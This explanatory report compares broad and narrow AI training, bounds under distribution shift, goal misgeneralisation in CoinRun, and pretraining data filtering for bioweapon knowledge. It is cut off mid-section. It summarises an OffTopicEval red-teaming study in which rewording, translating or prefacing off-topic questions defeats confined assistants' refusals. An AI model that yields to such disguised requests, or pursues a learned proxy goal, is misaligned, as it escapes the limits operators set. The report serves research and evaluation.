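# Broad and narrow training of AI systems, and how far each can be bounded and audited

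## What makes an AI system broad or narrow?

AI systems differ in how much their training covers and how many tasks they can do. Some do a single task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. Others, like the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text on nearly every subject, and people use them for tax questions, code and bedtime stories. Engineers and lawyers usually call the first kind narrow or task-specific and the second broad or general-purpose. The difference matters for safety because a bank, hospital or regulator wants to know what a system might do before relying on it, and a system with one task looks easier to limit and check than one with thousands.

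Whether it is easier depends on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for at least four things. Breadth of data is how many kinds of material and situations the training examples cover. The objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the share of past loans whose outcome the model predicts correctly. Capability is what the finished system can do if someone asks it in the right way. Permitted use is what the owner, a contract or a law allows people to do with it.

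Systems are often broad in one of these four respects and narrow in another. For example, a shop can instruct the chatbot on its website to discuss only deliveries, which makes its permitted use very narrow but leaves its capability as broad as before. Permitted use is the only one of the four that an owner can change in an afternoon without changing the model.

### How training works

In supervised training, the developer supplies inputs and the right answers. For example, a bank might label old loan applications as repaid or defaulted, then adjust a model until its predictions match the labels, hoping it will also predict well for new applicants. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes task-specific systems as almost always trained this way.

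Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a general model, needs no hand-labelled data. The developer hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and trains the model to predict it. This is usually called self-supervision. Wang and colleagues point out that it is strictly still supervised learning with a specific task, except that the text supplies the answers.

The objective behind a chatbot is as exact as the one behind a credit score. The model learns to guess missing words, and filling gaps in a chemistry textbook, a divorce petition and a football report takes some grasp of each. Developers want the resulting internal representation of language, which can serve many tasks, rather than the guessed words. An objective is narrow when it measures success at the job people want done, and broad when it is a proxy that rewards learning whatever patterns the data contain.

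Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google built on its general model Gemma 3. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest MedGemma on labelled chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung. When they fine-tuned plain Gemma 3 on the same examples, it gave the most common label every time, so the starting model matters as well as the examples.

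Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of right answers. The model makes an attempt, a rule or a judge grades it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Sellergren and colleagues used it to improve MedGemma's written X-ray reports. The reports then scored 30.3 on a measure of agreement with radiologists' reports, compared with 29.5 for the pretrained version.

None of these methods makes a system broad by itself. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, trained a small language model from scratch only on one engineering problem, the bending of beams. The model belongs to the same family of software as a chatbot, but they report that it can do nothing beyond that problem. They also treat restricting the data as a matter of degree, with training from scratch as the strong form and fine-tuning a general model as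 the weak one.

### Five systems compared

The table places five systems on the four dimensions. ESM-2 is a protein language model that researchers at Meta released in 2022. It learned by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up proteins, in millions of protein sequences.

| System | Data | Objective | Capability | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Narrow: past applications and repayments | Narrow: match the known outcome of each loan | Narrow: one score per applicant | Narrow: lending decisions |
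| AlphaFold | Narrow: protein structures and sequences | Mostly narrow: match known structures | Narrow: the 3D shape of a protein | Any research that needs a protein's shape |
| ESM-2 | Narrow: protein sequences | Broad within its field: predict hidden amino acids | Middling: a representation that serves many tasks in protein biology | Any protein research |
| MedGemma | Broad: general text and images, with medical material added | Broad at first, then aimed at medical answers and reports | Broad, and stronger in medicine than its base model | Building medical applications |
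| General chatbot confined to customer service | Broad | Broad: predict text, then give answers that people rate well | Broad | Narrow: one firm's customers and their questions |

The credit-scoring model and the customer-service chatbot are alike only in the last column. Someone who read only the contract or only the product label would think both systems were narrow.

A developer can train a narrow system with methods used for broad ones, and it stays narrow if everything it produces is of one kind. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is an example. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) used ordinary supervised learning to train it on structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. They also trained it to predict hidden residues in related sequences, much as ESM-2 does,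 and used its own confident predictions as further training data, drawn from predictions for about 350,000 sequences of unknown shape. Its output was still a set of atomic coordinates.

### Whether fine-tuning makes a general model narrow

Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task, for two reasons. First, most later training steps preserve the internal representation built during pretraining, so the model keeps its ability to take on a wide range of other tasks. Second, fine-tuning modifies a finished, working model, whereas a new task for a task-specific system usually means building again from scratch. A hospital can therefore fine-tune a model without knowing how its developers made it, and the developers don't need to know about the hospital.

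MedGemma fits this description well. Medical data made up only 2 percent of the training mixture when Sellergren and colleagues retrained the part of the model that reads images, and about 12 percent when they readapted the language part to work with the retrained image part. The rest was general data, which they kept to preserve the model's general abilities. The medical models scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on tests of general knowledge. Nothing in these results suggests that a general model becomes narrow because it is labelled medical, though how fine-tuning affects behaviour outside the chosen task is a larger question.

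A hospital triage model is harder to classify. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes fine-tuning MacBERT, a small language model pretrained on general Chinese text, on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests into categories. The model would seem to be general-purpose under Wang and colleagues' rule, though they concede that BERT-type models, which learn by self-supervision but do not write fluent text, do not fit their definition neatly.

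The rule seems right for an auditor who asks where the model's knowledge came from, since nobody at the hospital could list what the pretraining text contained. It helps much less for someone who asks what the system might output, because a classifier of this kind can only pick from its list of categories. Wang and colleagues wrote for policymakers, who care a good deal about who built what and who could have foreseen the harm. Statutes distinguish broad from narrow systems in their own ways.

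### Evaluation, bounds, elicitation and audits

Evaluating a system means running it on chosen inputs and scoring the outputs. A good example is CASP14, a 2020 contest in which AlphaFold and other methods predicted the shapes of proteins. Laboratories had recently solved these shapes but not yet made them public, so no method could have been trained on the answers. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

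A bound is a justified upper limit on what a system can do or how often it fails. The median at CASP14 is not a bound, since it leaves open how bad the worst prediction might be. Sometimes a system's design justifies the bound. A credit-scoring model returns only a number, so no application form can make it write a computer virus. That limit holds without any testing, but it covers only the kind of output, and the number can still be wrong or unfair.

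Testing can also support a bound on a system's failure rate, if the test inputs resemble those it will receive in use. This is often a fair assumption for task-specific systems. Wang and colleagues note that evaluators can define the inputs in advance and test the system on data that its developers held back from training.

The chatbot confined to customer service shows what happens when that assumption no longer holds. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used only written instructions to turn general language models into 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each assistant was supposed to answer questions within its job and refuse all others. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual exam questions on other subjects.

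This test is easy to score because the right response to every off-topic question is a refusal. Qwen-3 235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 99 percent of the legitimate questions and refused 99.3 percent of the off-topic ones. An operator might reasonably have stopped testing after seeing these results.

Lei and colleagues then reworded the same questions to look like part of the assistant's job, and the refusal rate fell to 28.7 percent. When they translated the disguised questions into Hindi, the rate was 61.6 percent. In a separate trial with a human resources assistant built on Meta's Llama-3.3, they let the model fail to refuse once and then continued. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9 percent to 2.8 percent.

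Each of these figures describes one way of asking, and customers can type anything, so none of them is an upper limit on failure. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible off-topic questions to test them all.

Some models did far better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.2 percent of the disguised questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.2 percent, so the collapse is not inevitable. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. But Lei and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient, and they show that leading closed models also step outside their assigned job when the questions are reworded further. A better score means fewer failures on the tested questions, but there is still no argument that covers inputs nobody tried.

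The same experiment shows why capability elicitation matters, the effort to get a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what it can do. Llama-3.3 at first refused only 4.2 percent of the disguised questions. When the researchers added a sentence after each user's message telling the model to go back to its instructions, it refused 85.4 percent and still answered nearly all the legitimate questions. A tester who had stopped at the first figure would have concluded that the model could not tell disguised questions from legitimate ones. The same sentence helped Gemma 3 little overall, because it also made the model refuse most legitimate questions, so one prompt does not work for every model. In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

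In an audit, outsiders or at least a separate team examine whether a system has the properties claimed for it. They may run evaluations and may also inspect records, training data and the model's internal workings. An auditor of a credit-scoring model might rerun the lender's accuracy test on the same held-back data, then check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of applicants. This is feasible because, as Wang and colleagues observe, different evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and measures can reproduce each other's results. Evaluators of a general model would first have to agree on what to measure.

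### Why the question matters in late 2026

Developers face a choice between narrow and general systems because the narrow ones are usually not the best. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wrote that the most competent systems in any field are now general ones, and that developers who want a model for one field typically fine-tune a general model. They allow for exceptions such as self-driving cars, which do not need to be trained on a broad range of text.

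People have argued about this most loudly in medicine. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with specialised assistants for doctors, and Nature Medicine published it in June 2026. In the published version, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging a conflict of interest and complaining that the general models might have trained on the test answers. The researchers stand by their results.

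*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) then found the reverse, with physicians rating OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped to develop and run the data collection for this preprint and paid the physicians, although none of the authors worked for OpenEvidence. The elicitation problem also applies here, since the preprint acknowledges that better prompts might have raised the general models' scores.

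Accounting for model size resolves much of the disagreement in this field. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 models, found that general models consistently outperformed medical ones and attributed this to scale. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found that the medical models did better on most datasets. Results from Sellergren and colleagues show how both findings can be true. On a set of medical exam questions, the smallest MedGemma scored 64.1 percent and the Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 52.4 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, scored 93.9 percent. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reasonably concludes that such comparisons do not show medical fine-tuning to be useless, since the models also differ in generation and scale of training.

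Small specialized models still outperform larger general ones on some tasks. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a triage model with about 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed a general model with seven billion, though only the triage model was trained on the hospital's data.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand and verify. Yet a firm that wants a customer-service assistant or a medical adviser in 2026 will usually start from a general model and try to restrict it through further training or instructions. Unless the restriction holds, the resulting system keeps the general model's other capabilities.

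## How does the breadth of training affect what a system learns?

A model trained on one kind of data often makes more mistakes on another. For example, a spam filter trained at an accounting firm may block a pharmacy's orders, because nearly every message about pills in the firm's email was junk. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those in which it is used. The usual remedy is broader training data. How well that works depends on how much error a shift can cause and on what the extra data contain.

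### A limit on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on this error for systems that choose between two answers, such as spam and not spam:

error in use ≤ training-domain error + ½ × distance between the domains + error of the best single rule

In symbols, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ, where h is the filter, S is the domain it trained on and T is the domain where people use it.

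The training-domain error is how often the filter is wrong about new email of the kind it learned from. Suppose this is 3 percent at the accounting firm.

The distance depends on which rules the filter's software can express. Any two of those rules disagree about some percentage of the firm's email and some percentage of the pharmacy's. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two percentages for any pair of rules. For example, if one rule flags every message that mentions pills and another flags nothing, they disagree only about messages that mention pills. If 1 percent of the firm's messages and 21 percent of the pharmacy's mention pills, the gap is 20 percentage points. If no other pair has a larger gap, half the distance is 20 points.

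The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one rule can achieve over both domains. If the best rule gets 2 percent of the firm's email wrong and 4 percent of the pharmacy's, λ is 2 + 4 = 6 percent. So the filter will get at most 3 + 20 + 6 = 29 percent of the pharmacy's email wrong.

The filter's error rate at the pharmacy can't exceed the best rule's error rate there (4 percent) plus the rate at which the two disagree there. At the accounting firm, they disagree on at most 5 percent of messages, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, and their error rates add up to 5 percent (3 + 2). Moving to the pharmacy raises their disagreement by at most 20 percentage points, to at most 25 percent. Adding the best rule's 4 percent limits the filter's error rate at the pharmacy to 29 percent.

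Broader training can lower the limit given by the formula. Suppose the builder trains a new filter on an equal mixture of both businesses' email. Any two rules disagree on the mixture at a rate halfway between their rates on the two businesses' email. This halves the gap between the training email and the pharmacy's email, so the distance term falls from 20 points to 10. The best rule gets 3 percent of the mixture wrong and still gets 4 percent of the pharmacy's email wrong, which adds 7 points. If the new filter gets 4 percent of the mixture wrong, the limit falls from 29 percent to 21.

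Breadth can also make things worse. If accountants consider drug advertisements spam but pharmacists want to read them, no single rule suits both groups, so the last term grows.

With enough data from the domain where people will use the system, other data stop being useful. Ben-David and colleagues studied a simple classifier that sorted Amazon reviews into favourable and unfavourable. For a classifier of that complexity, and a typical difference between reviews of different products, they calculated a threshold of 3,130 labelled reviews of the target product. Above that number, according to their formula, it is best to ignore reviews of other products, however many there are. The threshold rises in proportion to the classifier's complexity, so a more flexible model has more to gain from data from other domains.

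### Why the limit is seldom usable for large models

To calculate the last term, a builder needs correct labels from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a builder with enough of them would not need to use data from other domains. They could reasonably assume that the term was small for product reviews, since words like "waste" and "love" mean much the same in reviews of novels and deep fryers.

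The distance is also hard to calculate, because finding the worst pair of rules is intractable even for simple classifiers. The researchers instead trained a second classifier to tell reviews of one product from reviews of another, which gives an underestimate. Even so, when they compared books or DVDs with clothing, the distance alone came out well above one half, and tossing a coin gets only half of two-way choices wrong. Statisticians call a limit this high vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out none of the outcomes people were worried about.

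The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a limited sample. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, roughly what the researchers had, the allowance for their classifier is nearly 10, or almost 1,000 percentage points of error. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take about 98 million reviews per domain. The researchers did not expect meaningful numbers from so little data. The theory was still a useful guide, since training on products more distant from clothing did lead to more errors on clothing.

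Larger models make the problem worse. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, explain that the distance between the training inputs and the new ones is largest whenever some available rule can perfectly separate them. A large neural network can usually tell a book review from a shirt review, so the limit on its error exceeds 100 percent even if it judges shirt reviews well.

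They argue that the older theory is broader than necessary, because it covers every rule the software could express and a builder cares about only one. They instead train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the training data and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled data from the new domain. They then add the rise in disagreement and a sampling allowance to the classifier's known error. The total is a valid limit on the classifier's error in the new domain if the true answers differ from the classifier's no more than the critic's do.

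On 11 image collections, this limit held in 98.9 percent of cases, excluding training methods that deliberately hide the difference between domains. It differed from the true error by about 15 percentage points on average. Earlier methods that only estimate the error came closer, within 7 to 11 points, but understated it in 70 to 88 percent of cases. A hospital would probably prefer the cautious number. The method still needs a sample from the new domain, and Rosenfeld and Garg accept that no one can put a limit on error under distribution shift without some assumption. They tested it only on image classifiers with fixed lists of answers.

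Researchers struggle to prove a useful limit on a language model's error rate on new text, even when that text is of the same kind as the training text. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard formulas often produce limits above 100 percent because the models have so many parameters, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the same explanation. Some researchers have obtained better limits for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 by compressing or otherwise altering the models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that it is unclear whether those limits apply to the original models.

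*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* bounds a model's prediction error by counting the internal features the model uses rather than its parameters. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the measured error was 6.43 bits and the guaranteed maximum was 13.60. That maximum is below the roughly 18 bits expected from random guessing, but a model with an error that high would still be useless.

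*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the most direct results on a change of domain. The researchers trained each model by reinforcement learning in one of four domains, then tested compressed versions in the other three. All twelve combinations gave a usable minimum accuracy, and nine improved on the base model. Calculating this minimum requires labelled examples from the new domain, so the method can confirm that a model works there but can't predict it in advance.

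### When narrow data leave the goal ambiguous

The error rate also doesn't show what a system does when it is wrong. The best-known demonstration of this is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple platform game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses the player's moves, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

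Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. They consider it potentially worse than a loss of skill, since an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

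The objective was correct throughout training, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so more testing on similar levels could not have distinguished them. The two rules never disagree in the training domain but often disagree in the new one, and Ben-David and colleagues' distance measures this difference.

A raw score can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a later run with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels where the coin had been moved, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent running to the right will often bump into the coin on the way, and the small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

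Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned instead. It might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, so they made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future rewards gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different wrong goals from the same levels.

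Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal is the right one. In a maze experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the intended goal was to find the line or to find the yellow thing.

### How much variety settles the goal

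A program generated CoinRun's training levels with different layouts, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route. But the coin's position did not vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Doing so in a larger share of levels improved the result further.

In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Training in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese might be. The agent kept using the location as a shortcut until the area was quite large.

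Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few unusual examples may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level, and training stops once its average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the coin moves in 1 percent of the levels, an agent that misses every moved coin loses at most 0.01 on average. That is within the tolerance, so training may never correct it. They prove that such an agent can exist whenever the share of unusual levels is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates, but they don't claim that training will always find it.

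In the paper's own experiments with three simple maze games, ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to be unusual to teach the intended goal in two of the games, and about 1 percent in the third. The paper notes that the CoinRun experiments never tried a share between zero and 2 percent. Developers evidently can't rely on a fixed amount of variety to be safe.

The paper's preferred methods train the agent more often on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese has moved, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the game with cheese in a corner, all versions of this approach worked even when only 1 percent of levels were unusual. In the most complicated game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

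In theory, a perfect version of this method can't produce the wrong goal on any level within the range it searches. The guarantee also assumes that developers can train on the unusual levels and reward the right behaviour there. If every situation they can simulate has the coin at the end, the system could still learn the wrong goal.

Breadth of data therefore helps when it includes cases that separate the intended goal from goals the system could learn instead. A million more levels with the coin at the end would have made the CoinRun agent better at reaching the end, but would not have taught it to seek the coin. Learning the wrong goal does no harm if the coin is always at the end. The same may be true of a narrow system with tightly controlled inputs, though someone still has to make sure the inputs stay that way.

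### Can a strong narrow system learn from scratch?

Narrow data may also fail to teach the skill itself. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a group of binary digits (bits) contains an odd or even number of ones.

In a small version of the task, the input has two control bits and four task bits. The first control bit switches on subtask A, which is to find the parity of task bits 1 and 2. The second switches on subtask B, which does the same for task bits 3 and 4. Suppose the task bits are 1, 1, 0, 1. With only subtask A on, the answer is even, because bits 1 and 2 contain two ones. With only subtask B on, the answer is odd, because bits 3 and 4 contain a single one. With both on, the answer is the parity of all four task bits, which is odd because they contain three ones.

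The network is given only inputs and answers. The hard part is learning which bits belong to which subtask.

In one experiment, the task had four subtasks of four bits each, hidden among 64 task bits. The researchers wanted networks to learn a composite question that combined all four subtasks and so depended on 16 bits. They trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the composite question and four simple questions, one for each subtask. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite question, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite question alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

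Only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were about the composite question, yet the successful networks learned it. The simple questions probably helped by breaking the problem into parts. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that has already learned the four small groups only has to combine four answers.

If this is right, a network with two hidden layers should have an advantage, because it can find the four answers in the first layer and combine them in the second. Such networks did learn much faster, but 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite question from the mixture. Michaud and colleagues conclude that some of the benefit of broad data must come from another source, which they can't identify.

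They warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. The warning seems right, because parity is an extreme case in which a network that finds 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing. Most real skills are useful even when partly learned, as when someone who knows half the rules of French grammar can still order a meal in French.

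The experiment also supports only a modest kind of breadth. The networks needed the four subtasks that made up the composite question, and nothing in the result suggests that unrelated ones would have helped. So a developer who knew the prerequisites of a skill could perhaps train on those alone. Nobody has a list of the prerequisites for a task like programming, which is one reason to train on everything. Other experiments test what happens when developers deliberately leave material out.

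### Making a narrow model from a general one

Developers can also train a network broadly first, then remove what it doesn't need for a chosen task. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that seem to matter least for the task. Developers usually then train the network further to repair the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's answers, including the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

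The first comparison used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7 percent accuracy, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones with at least 97 percent accuracy. For a given number of training examples, pruning produced smaller networks than either distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach 97 percent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and its output.

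They then tried language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and compared it with small models trained either on Python code alone or to imitate a larger Llama model. Pruning again needed much less data to produce a model of a given size and quality. The researchers call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model, and all of them could probably do better.

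The comparison favours pruning by leaving out the cost of training the general model. That is fair for a developer who can download Llama for free, but it doesn't show that a narrow system would be cheap to make if there were no general models to prune.

Michaud and colleagues estimated how much each part of the model mattered for Python and deleted the least important parts. At first this worked better than deleting parts at random, but after a moderate amount of further training the two pruned models were practically the same. If the original model had kept its knowledge of Python in one place and its knowledge of cookery in another, random deletion should have done lasting harm. Apparently it spreads each skill over many parts and uses the same parts for several skills.

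This makes it hard to tell whether a pruned model has really become narrow. The problem is clearer in the parity networks, which the researchers trained on two separate families of subtasks and then pruned to keep only the first. In some networks, a little retraining brought back part of the second skill. The researchers also tried further training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero unless the chosen task needed them. After this, retraining no longer recovered the second skill.

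They did not run the equivalent test on the digit or language models. A network pruned for even digits might still recognise a seven, and the pruned Llama might still write an essay. Pruning clearly made the models smaller and therefore cheaper to run. Someone who wants a model that can do nothing except Python would also need evidence of how it performs on other tasks.

### Do specialists outperform generalists?

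Researchers disagree about whether broad training helps or hurts a system's performance. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialized systems will outperform general ones. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better on those than one that spreads the same resources over many. Their favourite example is chess, where an inexpensive program now beats Magnus Carlsen.

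The chess example compares a specialised program with a human, but a comparison with a general AI model would be more relevant. The theorem also has limited relevance, because it covers all possible problems, and most of those are meaningless patterns that nobody would want to solve. Useful tasks have a lot in common, and training on one can help with another, as happened with the parity networks. The argument about finite resources holds only if the tasks compete for those resources.

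Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to specialise in what they can do, but they don't recommend narrow training data, and the training beneath that specialisation may be very broad. They want systems that adapt quickly to new tasks, and they propose self-supervised learning as a promising way to acquire generic knowledge first. They offer arguments but no measurements of their own.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues against general systems, but it cites Stein's paradox, which is the statistical case for breadth. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities once each, with the same known amount of random error in each measurement. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, but combining all three measurements gives estimates that are more accurate on average.

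Suppose the readings are 3, 2 and 1, each with a standard error of 1. Stein's method adds up their squares, which gives 14, and multiplies each reading by 1 − 1/14. The estimates become about 2.79, 1.86 and 0.93. Whatever the true values are, this procedure has a lower expected total squared error than leaving the readings alone. It works because random error tends to make the readings more spread out than the true values.

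El-Mhamdi and colleagues see two weaknesses in this argument for general AI. It leaves out the cost of computing, which may be far higher for a system that learns from everything. It also depends on all the data being safe to learn from, although broad data may contain private information or examples planted to corrupt the model. Their other reasons for preferring specialised systems concern security and auditing more than accuracy.

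Stein's method reduces the total error over all three quantities, but the estimate of any one of them can get worse. A firm that cares about a single task therefore has no guarantee that the method will improve its estimate. It can still benefit when the other data are related. For example, a film service can use the preferences of similar viewers to guess what a new customer will like.

Measurements from real fields are more helpful. In the medical comparisons described earlier, specialisation improved a small model, but a far larger general model still beat the specialised one.

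*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives a more dramatic example from translating ordinary questions into SQL, the language that most databases use. The base model was right 4 percent of the time. After training on this task, a compressed version was right 64 percent of the time, with a guaranteed minimum of 56 percent. For models trained on the other three domains, the guaranteed minimum on SQL was below 13 percent. By contrast, training in any of the other domains improved general reasoning.

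The specialist model clearly did best on SQL, but it was compared only with its own base model and others fine-tuned from that base. The result therefore doesn't show that it would beat a much larger general model, and the medical scores are a reason for caution. Still, the comparison shows that the value of specialised training depends on the task. A skill with its own strict syntax seems to gain little from training on other tasks, whereas general reasoning gains from training on almost any task.

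These results suggest that much of the dispute comes from comparing different things. Extra training on the right task usually helps a model of a given size, but a far larger general model may do better still, if developers can choose one. When developers have plenty of data from the exact domain of use, as with the 3,130 reviews, other data may add nothing.

Protein structure prediction is the best example of success within a single domain. AlphaFold far outperformed its rivals without learning from any general text. Its designers had thousands of proteins with known structures and a very large number of sequences without them, so the data were varied despite covering a narrow subject. Those data probably contained everything it needed to learn about folding, and no one has found that adding unrelated text helps.

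Driving is the other common example, though Michaud and colleagues mention it without offering data. Even if a driving system gains nothing from general text, driving is narrow only in subject, because the training still has to cover snow, roadworks, broken traffic lights and animals on the road. A car trained only on quiet streets, where following the vehicle in front always worked, might fail as the CoinRun agent did if that vehicle turned into a ditch.

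## Does leaving material out of the training data limit what a model can do?

Developers can also narrow a general model by removing one subject from its pretraining data, a method called data filtering. They mainly filter out knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as the biology behind biological weapons. A model can't repeat what it never learned, so filtering seems like a way to bound a general model's capabilities.

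The alternatives to leaving material out start with a model that already has the knowledge. A developer can train the model to refuse certain questions, or try to erase the knowledge with further training, which is called unlearning. Neither works well against people who can retrain the model. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

### Removing documents or single words

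O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from a training set of 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). A language model first extracted keywords, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for these keywords and kept about 92 percent of the documents without further checks. A small classifier checked the rest and discarded only those that seemed to be about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

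The keyword search makes many mistakes on its own. For example, a guide to vaccinating puppies might mention pathogens and viral strains without helping anyone make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues still used the search alone for their strongest filter because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text. That filter discarded 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version added the classifier, but only in the final stage of training.

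A document filter has to keep or discard the whole of a newspaper story about a hospital's budget, even if only one sentence is about drug doses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term.

They tried two ways of dropping the flagged tokens. In one, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them. The first method keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them.

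A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

Their own experiments removed medical knowledge while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because the models they could train were too small to have any. In one comparison, they filtered out between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens and trained models with 521 million parameters on the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents.

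### How much capability a filter removes

Researchers judge a filter by comparing a model trained on the filtered data with one of the same size trained on unfiltered data. They measure how much ability the first model loses in the removed field, how much it keeps elsewhere, and how much further training it would need to regain what it lost.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on an existing multiple-choice exam on biology related to weapons. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on it.

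The filtered models scored lower than the ordinary one on the multiple-choice version. But circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, lowered scores further. The filtered models showed no visible decline on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

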